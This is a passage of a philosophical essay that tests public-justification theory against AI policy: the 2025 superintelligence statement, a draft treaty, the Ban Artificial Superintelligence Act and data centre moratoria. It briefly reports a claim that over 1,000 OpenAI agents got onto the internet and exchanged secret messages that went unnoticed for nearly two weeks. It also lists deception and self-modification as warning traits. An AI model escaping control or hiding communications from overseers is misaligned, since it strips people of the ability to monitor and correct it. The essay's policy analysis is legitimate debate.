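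It would be hard to show that anyone had violated the statement, because descriptions of what it covers differ. The context paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release says "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed all humans on two thirds of cognitive tasks, and none on the rest, would fit the second description but not the first. Wolfsthal talks about AGI, which usually means AI about as capable as a human, and says that it must not be "unleashed", which might allow a company to build it and keep it in the laboratory.

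The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition either. In October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for a global AI oversight body, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). Such a body could enforce a prohibition, or it could supervise developers who were allowed to continue. The statement also does not mention penalties, such as fines or prison sentences, though a 2026 bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, turned the demand into legal provisions.

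The prohibition might last two years or forever, depending on who judges whether scientists have reached a "broad" consensus and how many dissenters that allows. Reports of the Institute's poll also differ on the standard of safety. Fortune reports that 64% wanted to wait until superintelligence is "provably safe", while Hardin reports that they wanted to wait until scientists agree it is safe. These are different standards, since scientists often agree on things that nobody has proved.

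Signatories can fill these gaps in incompatible ways. Russell describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". A licensing scheme with demanding tests could meet that requirement. Moore's words suggest a lasting ban, since passing a safety test would not make an immoral act moral. He might expect that scientists will never agree, or rely on the public to refuse. As long as nobody can show that superintelligence is safe, the two readings forbid the same thing. But if a developer passed the tests, Russell's rule would let her go ahead and a lasting ban would not.

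In the notation of the last section, let *rᵢ* be the rule that signatory *i* takes the sentence to describe. Her signature is evidence that *rᵢ* ≻ᵢ *N*, meaning that she prefers that rule to having none. Public justification requires a single rule *r* such that *r* ≻ᵢ *N* for every citizen *i*. The signatures don't show that such a rule exists, because signatories may have different rules in mind, and some may prefer having no rule to having the one another signatory has in mind.

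There may still be a rule that all the signatories could accept. If people who read the statement as Russell does would prefer a lasting ban to no rule, and people on Moore's side would prefer safety tests to no rule, then both rules are acceptable to these signatories, and a vote could decide between them. Their signatures don't show whether they have these preferences. Someone who hopes that a safe superintelligence will eventually end poverty might prefer no rule to a permanent ban, and someone who thinks building superintelligence is immoral might reject a licence because it would give the state's approval to what he condemns. Even if all the signatories agreed, the state would still owe a justification to everybody who did not sign.

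### Incompletely theorised agreements

Agreement without shared reasons has a respectable history in law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement *incompletely theorised* when people settle on a practice or outcome but disagree about the principles behind it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, say such agreements suit cases where the theoretical dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. They credit this approach with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, among other achievements.

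Stix and Maas proposed the same approach for AI policy researchers, whom they saw as divided between those worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more powerful future systems. They feared that policymakers would treat a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups. As a hopeful precedent, they cited the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, kept to a few concrete goals, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. In AI, they suggested, both camps could back measures against machine-made disinformation, one to protect people from manipulation today and the other to help society think clearly when more dangerous systems arrive.

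Sunstein's idea and the convergence view have different purposes, though they are easily confused. An incompletely theorised agreement is a way for people to get something done, and it need only include those whose cooperation they want. The convergence view is a test of whether the state may coerce people, including those who never joined any agreement. But both share an important requirement that the practice itself be definite, even if the theory behind it is left incomplete.

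Stix and Maas warn that an agreement can be too vague to be useful. They contrast a certification scheme with named safety tests, which tells developers what to do, with a call for "responsible AI development", which does not. They think agreeing on such a call discourages people from arguing out their differences and produces no policy in return. The 2025 statement is more definite than that, since nobody can honestly sign it and support an unrestricted race, but it is much less definite than a certification scheme.

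The statement's organisers could answer that they were not drafting a law. According to the context paragraph, the purpose was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. People have common knowledge of something when they all know it and know that the others know it too, which can embolden someone who thought she was alone in her doubts. A short, loose text serves that purpose well. But the signatures show only that the signatories oppose a rush, not that they would accept any particular coercive rule.

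Sudarshan argues that agreements without shared reasons are fragile even when the rule is precise. In his example, Bryan and Elizabeth both call it just for a government to nationalise an industry only if it buys the shares at the market price. Bryan cares about property rights and Elizabeth about the public benefit. If the government gets technology that predicts the market better than private buyers can, Bryan may withdraw his support without changing his values. Sudarshan calls their agreement "merely verbal" because they both call the rule "just" but mean different things by the word. Gaus and Vallier can reply that a rule ought to lapse when someone no longer has sufficient reason to accept it, and that society can then adopt another rule that everyone accepts. But Bryan and Elizabeth at least know what the government has to pay. Russell and Moore may not agree on what the prohibition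 forbids, so a breakthrough in controlling AI could reveal that they had never supported the same rule.

### What detail costs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of superintelligence, drafted a treaty to describe what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice. The draft specifies most of what the statement leaves open.

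| Open question | Answer in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| What is superintelligence? | AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
| What may developers not do? | Train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or do research that advances towards superintelligence |
| Who enforces the rule? | National agencies and an international technical body, under a council where the United States and China each have a veto |
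| What are the penalties? | Punishments strong enough to deter researchers, sanctions on states and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities |
| How long does it last? | Indefinitely |
| Who can change it? | The council, by consensus |

The limit on training is a stand-in for a limit on ability, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The limit is strict enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations as it allows. In its definitions, the draft treaty presumes that a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

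Almost every answer gives somebody a reason to object. Moore wants rapid progress on powerful tools, but the limit would stop companies from training many of them unless they got an exemption. A signatory who joined to protect civil liberties might object to officials interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. One who fears China might refuse to give Beijing a veto. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and impose costs on industry. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist, and propose starting with milder measures such as transparency.

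The treaty's suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a long record of success in making AI systems safe and an established consensus that the methods work, but not public approval. A signatory who cared most about the Statement's second condition, public buy-in, would not find it in the treaty.

Signature counts are a poor measure of how much support a statement loses by adding detail. In a more specific letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page gives that letter 31,810 signatures, fewer than a quarter of the 2025 statement's 134,015. The 2025 statement's vaguer wording might explain the difference, but two and a half more years of public alarm about AI might equally explain it.

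Detail can also win support. The draft would bind China, which might satisfy the hawk in the earlier example, and allow exemptions for medical technology, which might satisfy the patient. Even the programmer, who thinks the state should not supervise what people do with their own computers, might tolerate it, because it requires monitoring only for clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

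These concessions depend on other parts of the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit at the same rate, and after three years it would be about 0.6 of a chip. Eventually the limit would cover ordinary home computers. The ban on research is partly meant to prevent this, so a negotiator who dropped it to win the scientists' support would probably lose the programmer's.

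## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: can objectors block a ban?

The terms of the 2025 statement could be vague, but a criminal law must be definite enough for a court to convict someone. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a criminal bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026 and released its full text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence. Opponents objected immediately, and on the convergence view even one sound objection may make the ban illegitimate.

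### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports the first as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second as one that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

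The first definition was originally broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, applied it to systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the same day, according to Axios, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The summary's wording might therefore have outlawed a product already on sale, giving people who relied on it an objection that the later wording may avoid.

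Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign, so it is unclear how strictly the department would treat it.

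Another provision would pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The bill combines a ban like option B in the earlier example with a licence like option L.

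Anyone who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built, and the United States would seek agreements to prevent its development elsewhere.

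The bill still had no number when its sponsors released it, according to Roll Call. It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

### Present people and the distant future

The sponsors argue mainly from dangers to people alive now. Casar says superintelligence could put at risk "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". Sanders fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, warns that bioweapons developed with AI might kill tens of millions of people. It also says that in July more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents found their own way onto the internet and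 exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill for similar reasons. In statements that Cappelletti quotes, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, objects to gambling on a technology that could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, says an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

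Sanders uses the phrase "the future of humanity" to complain that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" are making a decision that belongs to the American people and people throughout the world. The phrase could cover people born in a thousand years, but the people he says should decide are alive now. Neither sponsor appeals to the vast number of people who might live later, so someone who gives them no weight can accept the whole public case for the bill. A longtermist can privately add her own reasons.

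The sponsors also have an argument aimed at the developers. Sanders's office points out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each said they would stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards. A convergence theorist looks for this kind of reason because it comes from the developers' own stated standards. But the companies would judge for themselves when that point had come. They also promised to halt only until safeguards caught up, which would give them a reason to accept the pause but not the permanent ban.

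### Objections that might defeat the ban

Opponents of the bill offer several reasons for preferring no rule to the ban, any of which might be a defeater.

*Lost medical benefits.* ITIF (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, objects that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out how much risk such benefits might be worth. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist and compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everybody, it raises life expectancy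 when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. In the terms of the last section's formula, the possible gain is 1,360 years and the possible loss is 40. The result depends heavily on the promise of rejuvenation. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research can lower the risk while people wait, but more people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow, the best delay in these models is usually less than ten years. Never launching is best only if the risk is enormous and research does almost nothing to reduce it. So a patient who reasons as Bostrom does has a defeater for the permanent ban, but she might welcome a pause.

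The bill's pause could still worry her. Bostrom warns that a moratorium presented as brief can harden into a permanent ban, and this one would end only when the new department was fully staffed. Opponents of AI in Congress could prolong it by refusing to pay for the staff. (Bostrom lists several other ways in which a pause could backfire, and says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.)

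Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds Bostrom's approach reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He adds that many people, himself included, care about future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out. He is probably right about most people, but the convergence test does not use the average person's preferences. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from speed. If even one of them would rationally take the gamble, that person has a defeater.

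Casar's answer to the patient is that the bill would not pause all AI, and he says he is excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. But the rule on precursor characteristics may make those breakthroughs hard to achieve. A model that understands biology well enough to design a new treatment might also be able to help design a pathogen. If the department banned every such model, the patient could lose her cure long before anyone came close to superintelligence.

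*Rivalry with China.* ITIF argues that China will not stop just because the United States does, so the ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". That last point could trouble even the precautionary parent, who wants a ban for her children's sake. If China would build superintelligence anyway, an American ban might leave her children in the same danger and in a weaker country. The same concern that made her favour a ban would then give her a defeater.

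Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States could do the same with China now. But his bill would impose the American ban whether or not the talks succeeded. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The sponsors could satisfy many of them by having the ban take effect only when China adopted one too. A Chinese citizen who feared America could accept a Chinese ban on the same condition. But China could then block the American ban by refusing to adopt its own, and people who think the danger is urgent would get no protection in the meantime.

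A computer scientist might appeal to freedom of research, holding that the state may punish people for harming others but not for trying to find something out. The bill forbids developing a superintelligence as well as deploying one, so it would apply to her before she released anything. She could still publish theories about such systems, but that may not satisfy her much, because people in her field learn mostly by building things.

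Her objection is weaker if she accepts the laws against building nuclear weapons in private, as most scientists do. Her principle then has an exception for extremely dangerous experiments, and to be consistent, she has to explain why superintelligence doesn't fall under it. She might answer that superintelligence could do a great deal of good, whereas a nuclear weapon has no use except destruction. She might also say that the danger from superintelligence is unproven.

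Some objectors doubt the risk. ITIF says that many of the most dire risks "remain speculative" while the benefits are already tangible. Axios mentions critics who go further and consider talk of doom a form of hype for the AI industry. Moderate idealisation rules out some of this doubt. Someone who thinks that AI agents never escape their developers' control is missing easily available information, including the July incident at OpenAI, and her objection doesn't count until she has considered it. But she could know about that incident and still think that such agents are far from being able to destroy humanity. Sceptics like her need not oppose every rule. ITIF wants Congress to strengthen safety research and testing alongside development, which suggests that a citizen who shared its view might accept audits but still prefer no rule to a ban.

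### Can one objector stop almost any law?

At least some of these defeaters look sound. Critics of convergence think this shows that the theory is too demanding to be true, since almost any law will have some opponent with a decent reason. A little arithmetic shows how serious the problem is. Suppose that only one American adult in ten million has a defeater for some law, and that different people's reasons are independent. With about 260 million adults, the chance that nobody has a defeater is

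(1 − 10⁻⁷)^260,000,000 ≈ *e*⁻²⁶,

or about one in 200 billion. In reality people take their reasons from shared traditions, so the chance is higher than this. But every tradition would still have to accept the law. The same arithmetic applies to income tax, compulsory vaccination and the testing of medicines, and few people are willing to call all of those illegitimate.

Gaus and Vallier can reply that the critics confuse an objection with a defeater. People object to far more laws than they would rather do without. A businessman who hates paperwork, for example, may have an intelligible objection to the bill's charters. But if he hates the risk of an AI-made plague more, he ranks the charters above no rule and so has no defeater.

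Gaus also restricts whose rankings count. The state owes a justification only to what he calls good-willed moral agents, who accept that others are free and equal and want to live with them on fair terms. Billingham writes in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* that this excludes sociopaths, pure egoists and fundamentalists who want to repress other reasonable views. A patient who would accept a 97% chance of everyone's death for her own cure, and who gives the other deaths no weight, is a pure egoist and so has no veto. But someone persuaded by Bostrom's argument is not a pure egoist, because she believes the gamble would lengthen other people's lives as well as her own.

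These replies protect laws against murder and theft, which practically everyone of good will would prefer to having no such laws. They may also protect a charter scheme, but they do little for the permanent ban, since the patient, the security hawk and the sceptic can all be well informed, consistent and considerate of others. If the proper comparison is with having no rule, such objectors can block the ban. Gaus would not see this as a problem, because he expects the test to rule out many highly coercive laws. Anyone sure that the ban is necessary for human survival will more likely conclude that the test is flawed.

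### Disagreement about the test itself

Steven Wall, one of the critics to whom Gaus replied in 2010, objects instead that reasonable people disagree about public justification too. Convergence theorists condemn laws that force people to live by a moral view they reasonably reject, a fault Gaus calls moral authoritarianism. But many people reasonably reject the convergence test, so Wall argues that a theorist who uses the test to decide which laws are legitimate is imposing a controversial moral view of her own. To be consistent, she would have to accept a *reflexivity requirement*, under which a principle of public justification binds people only if it is itself publicly justified. The convergence principle would probably fail this requirement, and so defeat itself.

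Gaus rejects the requirement because the principle applies to coercive laws and is not itself a coercive law. He also argues that people already rely on something like it when they resent wrongdoing. It makes little sense to be indignant with someone for breaking a rule she had no sufficient reason to accept, so anyone who blames others is implicitly committed to justifying rules to them. Billingham replies that even people who accept this argument will disagree about exactly what it takes to justify a rule to someone. He also reports David Enoch's related objection that some people have no sufficient reason to endorse Gaus's principle, so the principle rules out moral demands that Gaus himself bases on it.

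Billingham agrees with Gaus that the theory does not defeat itself, but thinks Wall has found a real difficulty. He illustrates it with a law requiring drivers to fit cleaner exhaust technology at their own expense. Becky and Colin both hold the convergence view but disagree about how much to idealise citizens. Becky thinks the law is justified to everyone, because moderately idealised citizens would accept the scientific evidence for the technology. Colin thinks the evidence is disputed, so some moderately idealised citizens would still doubt that the law was worth the money.

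Two supporters of convergence could disagree about the superintelligence ban in the same way. One might think that any citizen who studied the evidence for a reasonable time would fear superintelligence enough to want a ban, while the other thinks that many would remain sceptical. The first would therefore treat a sceptic's objection as a mistake that idealisation corrects, and the second would count it as a defeater for the ban.

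Convergence theorists could respond by allowing a law only if it passes every version of the test that any reasonable citizen holds. Billingham calls this the *conjunctive* approach. It avoids overruling Colin, but hardly any law would pass, and Wall thinks it leads to anarchism. On the *non-conjunctive* approach, the state may enact a law that passes the correct version of the test even though some citizens believe it fails. The state can then still make laws, but it seems to impose Becky's view of legitimacy on Colin.

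Vallier tries to escape the dilemma by arguing that people who reject the test will nearly always have other reasons to accept the laws that matter. Someone who rejects it still has reason to want a law against assault, for example. When people have no such reasons, Vallier thinks the state should either drop the law or exempt them, and that no critically important law would be lost. Billingham answers that we can't say what reasons a citizen has until we decide how much to idealise her, which is exactly what Becky and Colin disagree about. Exemptions would also undermine a ban on superintelligence. The state can exempt a pacifist from military service and still have an army, but if it exempts even one capable laboratory from the ban, that laboratory may build superintelligence.

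Billingham himself accepts the non-conjunctive approach and denies that it is authoritarian. Becky supports the law because she believes that Colin's own values give him sufficient reason to accept it, so she is not asking him to live by hers. She should listen carefully when he says they don't, since his protest is strong evidence that she has idealised him wrongly, but she may still conclude that he is mistaken. Billingham compares this to the view that a law is legitimate if everyone subject to it has consented. Someone who holds that view needs people to consent to the law, but doesn't need them to agree that consent is what makes it legitimate.

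But almost anyone can make Becky's claim. Billingham imagines Denise, who believes that a respectable amount of good reasoning would lead everyone to Christianity, and that laws enforcing Christian morality are therefore justified to everyone. He notes that Christopher Eberle has raised a similar objection. A longtermist could say the same about her own view, and claim that the ban was already justified to anyone who had thought hard enough about the numbers. Billingham replies that there is a fact about how much idealisation is correct, and that Denise gets it wrong because many people would reason respectably and remain unconvinced.

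This makes the theory consistent, which is all Billingham claims, but it is less help to a legislator. She has no independent way to tell whether she resembles Becky or Denise, and the more certain she is about the danger of AI, the more likely she is to see every sceptic as someone who has not yet thought it through. Andrew Lister draws a more practical conclusion, that citizens would be free to disobey any law they believed to be unjustified. Billingham disagrees. He thinks the state may be entitled to enforce a law even when people disagree about whether it is justified, and that those who doubt it may still have a duty to obey. A developer who believes the ban wrongs her might therefore still have to comply.

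### Does the developer owe a justification?

All of this assumes that the state has to justify the ban but developers need not justify what they build. Supporters of the bill can challenge that assumption because a company that builds a superintelligence may be risking the lives of people who never agreed to the risk. Casar complains that companies' voluntary commitments reflect their own tolerance for risk, which "is not how this works in any other industry".

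Häggström makes the point in terms of consent, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning it. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. But a surgeon who is sure an operation would help still needs the patient's permission, and if half the patients on a ward agree, she may not operate on the rest. Superintelligence can't be launched only for the people who agree to it. A risk far below 97% would still matter. Bostrom puts a healthy young adult's chance of dying in a given year at between 0.05% and 0.08%, so a developer who creates a 1% chance of killing everyone exposes such a person to roughly 14 years' worth of normal risk.

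Gaus's side has a good case for keeping the burden on the state. People constantly expose one another to risk by driving, keeping dogs and heating their homes, and if everyone needed everyone else's consent, nobody could do much. A free society usually lets people act and makes them pay for the harm they cause. On this view, the baseline is present law, including negligence law, and the ban must be better than that baseline from every citizen's point of view. Doubt about the danger helps the developer, because one reasonable sceptic is enough to defeat the ban.

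But negligence law depends on having a court, a plaintiff and a solvent defendant after the accident. Human extinction would leave none of these, so present law offers no remedy for the worst risk. Driving also differs because most drivers benefit from being allowed to drive and each imposes only a small risk on others, whereas a few companies building superintelligence would impose a large risk on everybody.

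The case for putting the burden on developers can start from Gaus's own premise that nobody has natural authority over anyone else. Someone who decides that eight billion people will run a serious risk of death seems to claim that authority. She may not be coercing them, but one can wrong people without coercing them, as a doctor does by experimenting on a sleeping patient. The convergence principle usually applies only to coercive rules, so convergence theorists would have to extend it to cover such acts.

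If they did, the baseline would be a world in which nobody builds a superintelligence, and a developer would need to show each citizen that building one was better than that. The earlier example of six fictional citizens shows how much depends on the choice of baseline, because their rankings stay the same and only the baseline changes.

| Option | Who blocks it if the baseline is no rule | Who blocks it if the baseline is a ban |
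|---|---|---|
| No rule (N) | Baseline | Longtermist, religious citizen, worker, parent |
| Reporting and audits (R) | Nobody | Longtermist, religious citizen, worker |
| Licensing (L) | Nobody | Longtermist, religious citizen |
| Ban (B) | Security hawk, patient | Baseline |

If the baseline is a ban, the longtermist and the religious citizen can each block every alternative, including the licence that four of the six citizens prefer. Doubt about the facts now counts against the developer, because she must convince people who reasonably fear her system, and a sceptic's confidence that it is safe gives them no reason to accept it.

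Changing the baseline therefore gives the veto to different people but does not remove the holdout problem. Häggström says that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which even he might find "a bit much", and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. But if a majority is enough to permit the risk, supporters of the ban need to explain why the state should have to satisfy everybody before preventing it. If a majority is enough for both, the six citizens would end up with licensing, because they prefer the ban to no rule by 4 to 2 and licensing to the ban by the same margin.

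Bostrom would reject the new baseline for another reason. He argues that a world without superintelligence is not safe, because about 170,000 people die in it every day and other technologies may also threaten humanity. The patient can add that a state enforcing the ban stops people who are trying to save her, which goes beyond failing to save her itself. But while she may ask a willing rescuer for help, she can't usually demand that he endanger her neighbours to provide it.

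The developer seems to owe people a justification for a danger this large and hard to reverse, provided the evidence for the danger is good enough to persuade many well-informed people. This argument supports only part of the bill. A developer who lacks a justification today may have one later, once safety research has advanced, and a permanent ban would stop her even then. The pause and the charters fit the argument better because they require her to satisfy a regulator before she goes ahead.

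How long the patient would have to wait depends on what the others may veto. If the religious citizen can refuse because he thinks building any artificial mind is wrong, no amount of safety research will satisfy him, and the ban will last as long as anyone shares his view. If he can veto only what would endanger him, his veto lapses once the danger is gone. The state would then have to justify any remaining ban in the ordinary way, to the patient as well as to him.

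## Data centre moratoria: one restriction serving many ends

A pause needs a condition for ending it, and people who support a pause for different reasons may want different conditions. The American campaign against data centres, the warehouses of servers on which companies train and run AI models, has brought together households worried about electricity bills, neighbours worried about water and noise, critics of big technology companies, and people who fear that AI will cause human extinction. They can all support a halt to construction, but few of them would agree on when to lift it.

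### What the federal bill would halt

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would stop companies nationwide from building AI data centres or upgrading existing ones. Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the bill on 25 March 2026, about six months before Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. It covers every site where companies develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average use of 16,000 American homes, if the site has liquid cooling or very high-power server racks. Companies could keep using their existing data centres, so the bill would slow the growth of AI without stopping anyone from training a model.

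Building could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws that expressly ended the halt and met a long list of conditions:

- The federal government must review AI products before release and approve them as safe for working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity".
- Workers must share in the gains from AI, and policies must prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres must not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive subsidies.
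- New data centres must create union jobs, and the communities they affect must have the power to approve or reject them.

The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build a destructive AI (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

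S&P Global (2026), a financial information company, says the bill's sweep and vagueness "suggest theatrics". A later Congress could repeal the halt without meeting any of the bill's conditions. But the conditions are a good record of how many different things supporters of a halt want.

### Forty-one local votes

Towns and counties have acted while the federal bill has stalled. More than 100 communities had enacted moratoria by March, according to Sanders's office. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York later ordered a temporary statewide halt, citing data centres' energy and water use.

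On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The industry lost 40 of them, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups competing over AI policy. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The 40 wins out of 41 don't show agreement on a single rule, because voters in different places were answering different questions. The measures tracked in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) included bans, limits on power use, zoning referendums, agreements with developers and advisory questions. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) counts 21 measures in Ohio alone. Voters in Granville, Urbana, Piqua and two other Ohio communities approved outright bans, while those in Defiance, Conneaut, Oregon and Sunbury banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A company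 could therefore still build a 20-megawatt data centre in Defiance but not in Granville.

Voters also had different reasons. Trapnell lists data centres' demand for water and electricity, the land they take up, and noise from their cooling systems and generators. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds anger about pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions local control.

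Some campaigners object mainly to the companies. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, treats the construction boom as a corporate power grab that leaves towns with the costs and companies with the profits. The federal bill's findings include the risk of extinction, quoting Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out".

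### When each supporter would lift the halt

Each reason implies its own condition for allowing construction again. The table sets these conditions beside the closest requirements in the federal bill.

| Supporter | Would lift the halt when | Closest requirement in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Household worried about bills | Data centres pay for their own power and grid upgrades | No increase in consumers' bills |
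| Neighbour worried about water, noise or land | The developer recycles its cooling water and cuts the noise, or builds elsewhere | Affected communities can approve or reject each project |
| Climate campaigner | New data centres run on clean power | No worsening of climate change |
| Worker who fears automation | The law protects jobs or shares the gains | Policies against displacement, and shared wealth |
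| Critic of corporate power | A few companies no longer control the technology | No subsidies, and shared wealth |
| Safety advocate | Developers can show that their systems are safe | Government approval before release |

Citizens may stop having sufficient reason to support the halt on different dates. The bill would keep the halt until the last of these dates, when it had satisfied everybody on the list. The convergence test allows the halt only until the first, because from then on at least one citizen has no sufficient reason to accept it. Suppose that data centres start paying their full costs in 2027 and that researchers learn how to make advanced AI safe in 2035. If the household cares only about its bills, the state would enforce the halt for eight years after it could no longer justify it to the household.

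Because of the presumption in favour of liberty, the halt is a problem once the household no longer has any reason to support it, even if the household doesn't campaign against it. By then, the household might also have reasons to oppose a halt, such as the property tax that a data centre would pay to the local school.

A safety advocate could reply that a household with good information would worry about extinction as well as its bills, so its date is later than it thinks. That is true of some households, but others could study the evidence and remain sceptical, like those who object to the superintelligence ban. Moderate idealisation would not change these households' minds.

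A better solution is to divide the halt into several rules. A law on grid costs would protect the household, a standard for cooling systems would protect the neighbour's water, and a licence for advanced models would address the safety advocate's fear. Each rule would need its own justification, and the state could keep one after dropping another. But dividing the halt would leave the safety advocate with fewer allies, which may be why some supporters of a halt dislike partial remedies. In September, News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reported that the House had overwhelmingly passed a bill requiring state regulators to consider whether data centres should cover their electricity costs. E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* quoted Food & Water Watch, which worked with Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez on the moratorium,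 as saying "this is not it" about a bipartisan bill on the same problem.

Congress has since partly satisfied the household. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) became law on 3 December 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). It directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from one sponsor's office that data centres could pay about $35 billion more towards transmission over ten years than under existing policy. Divided among roughly 130 million households, that is at most about $27 a year each.

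The household's condition may still be only partly met. In *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (2026), the engineer Kevin Kircher and the environmental scholar Mijin Cha point out that the cost rule covers electricity but not natural gas, whose price data centres can also push up. The Senate has already passed a follow-up bill that would exempt data centres that mainly provide internet access or other communications services. Johnson's *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (2026) quotes an analysis by the environmental law group Earthjustice, which thinks the exemption could extend to all cloud services and chatbots such as ChatGPT.

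The federal bill's own conditions are a bigger problem for the safety advocate. They require the government to approve AI products before release, but a system could escape its developer's control during training or testing, before there was any product to approve. Congress could therefore meet every condition and end the halt while her reason for supporting it remained. Local bans address her concern even less. If Granville turns a data centre away, its residents avoid the noise, but a model trained in the next state is just as dangerous to them.

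### The unions that build data centres

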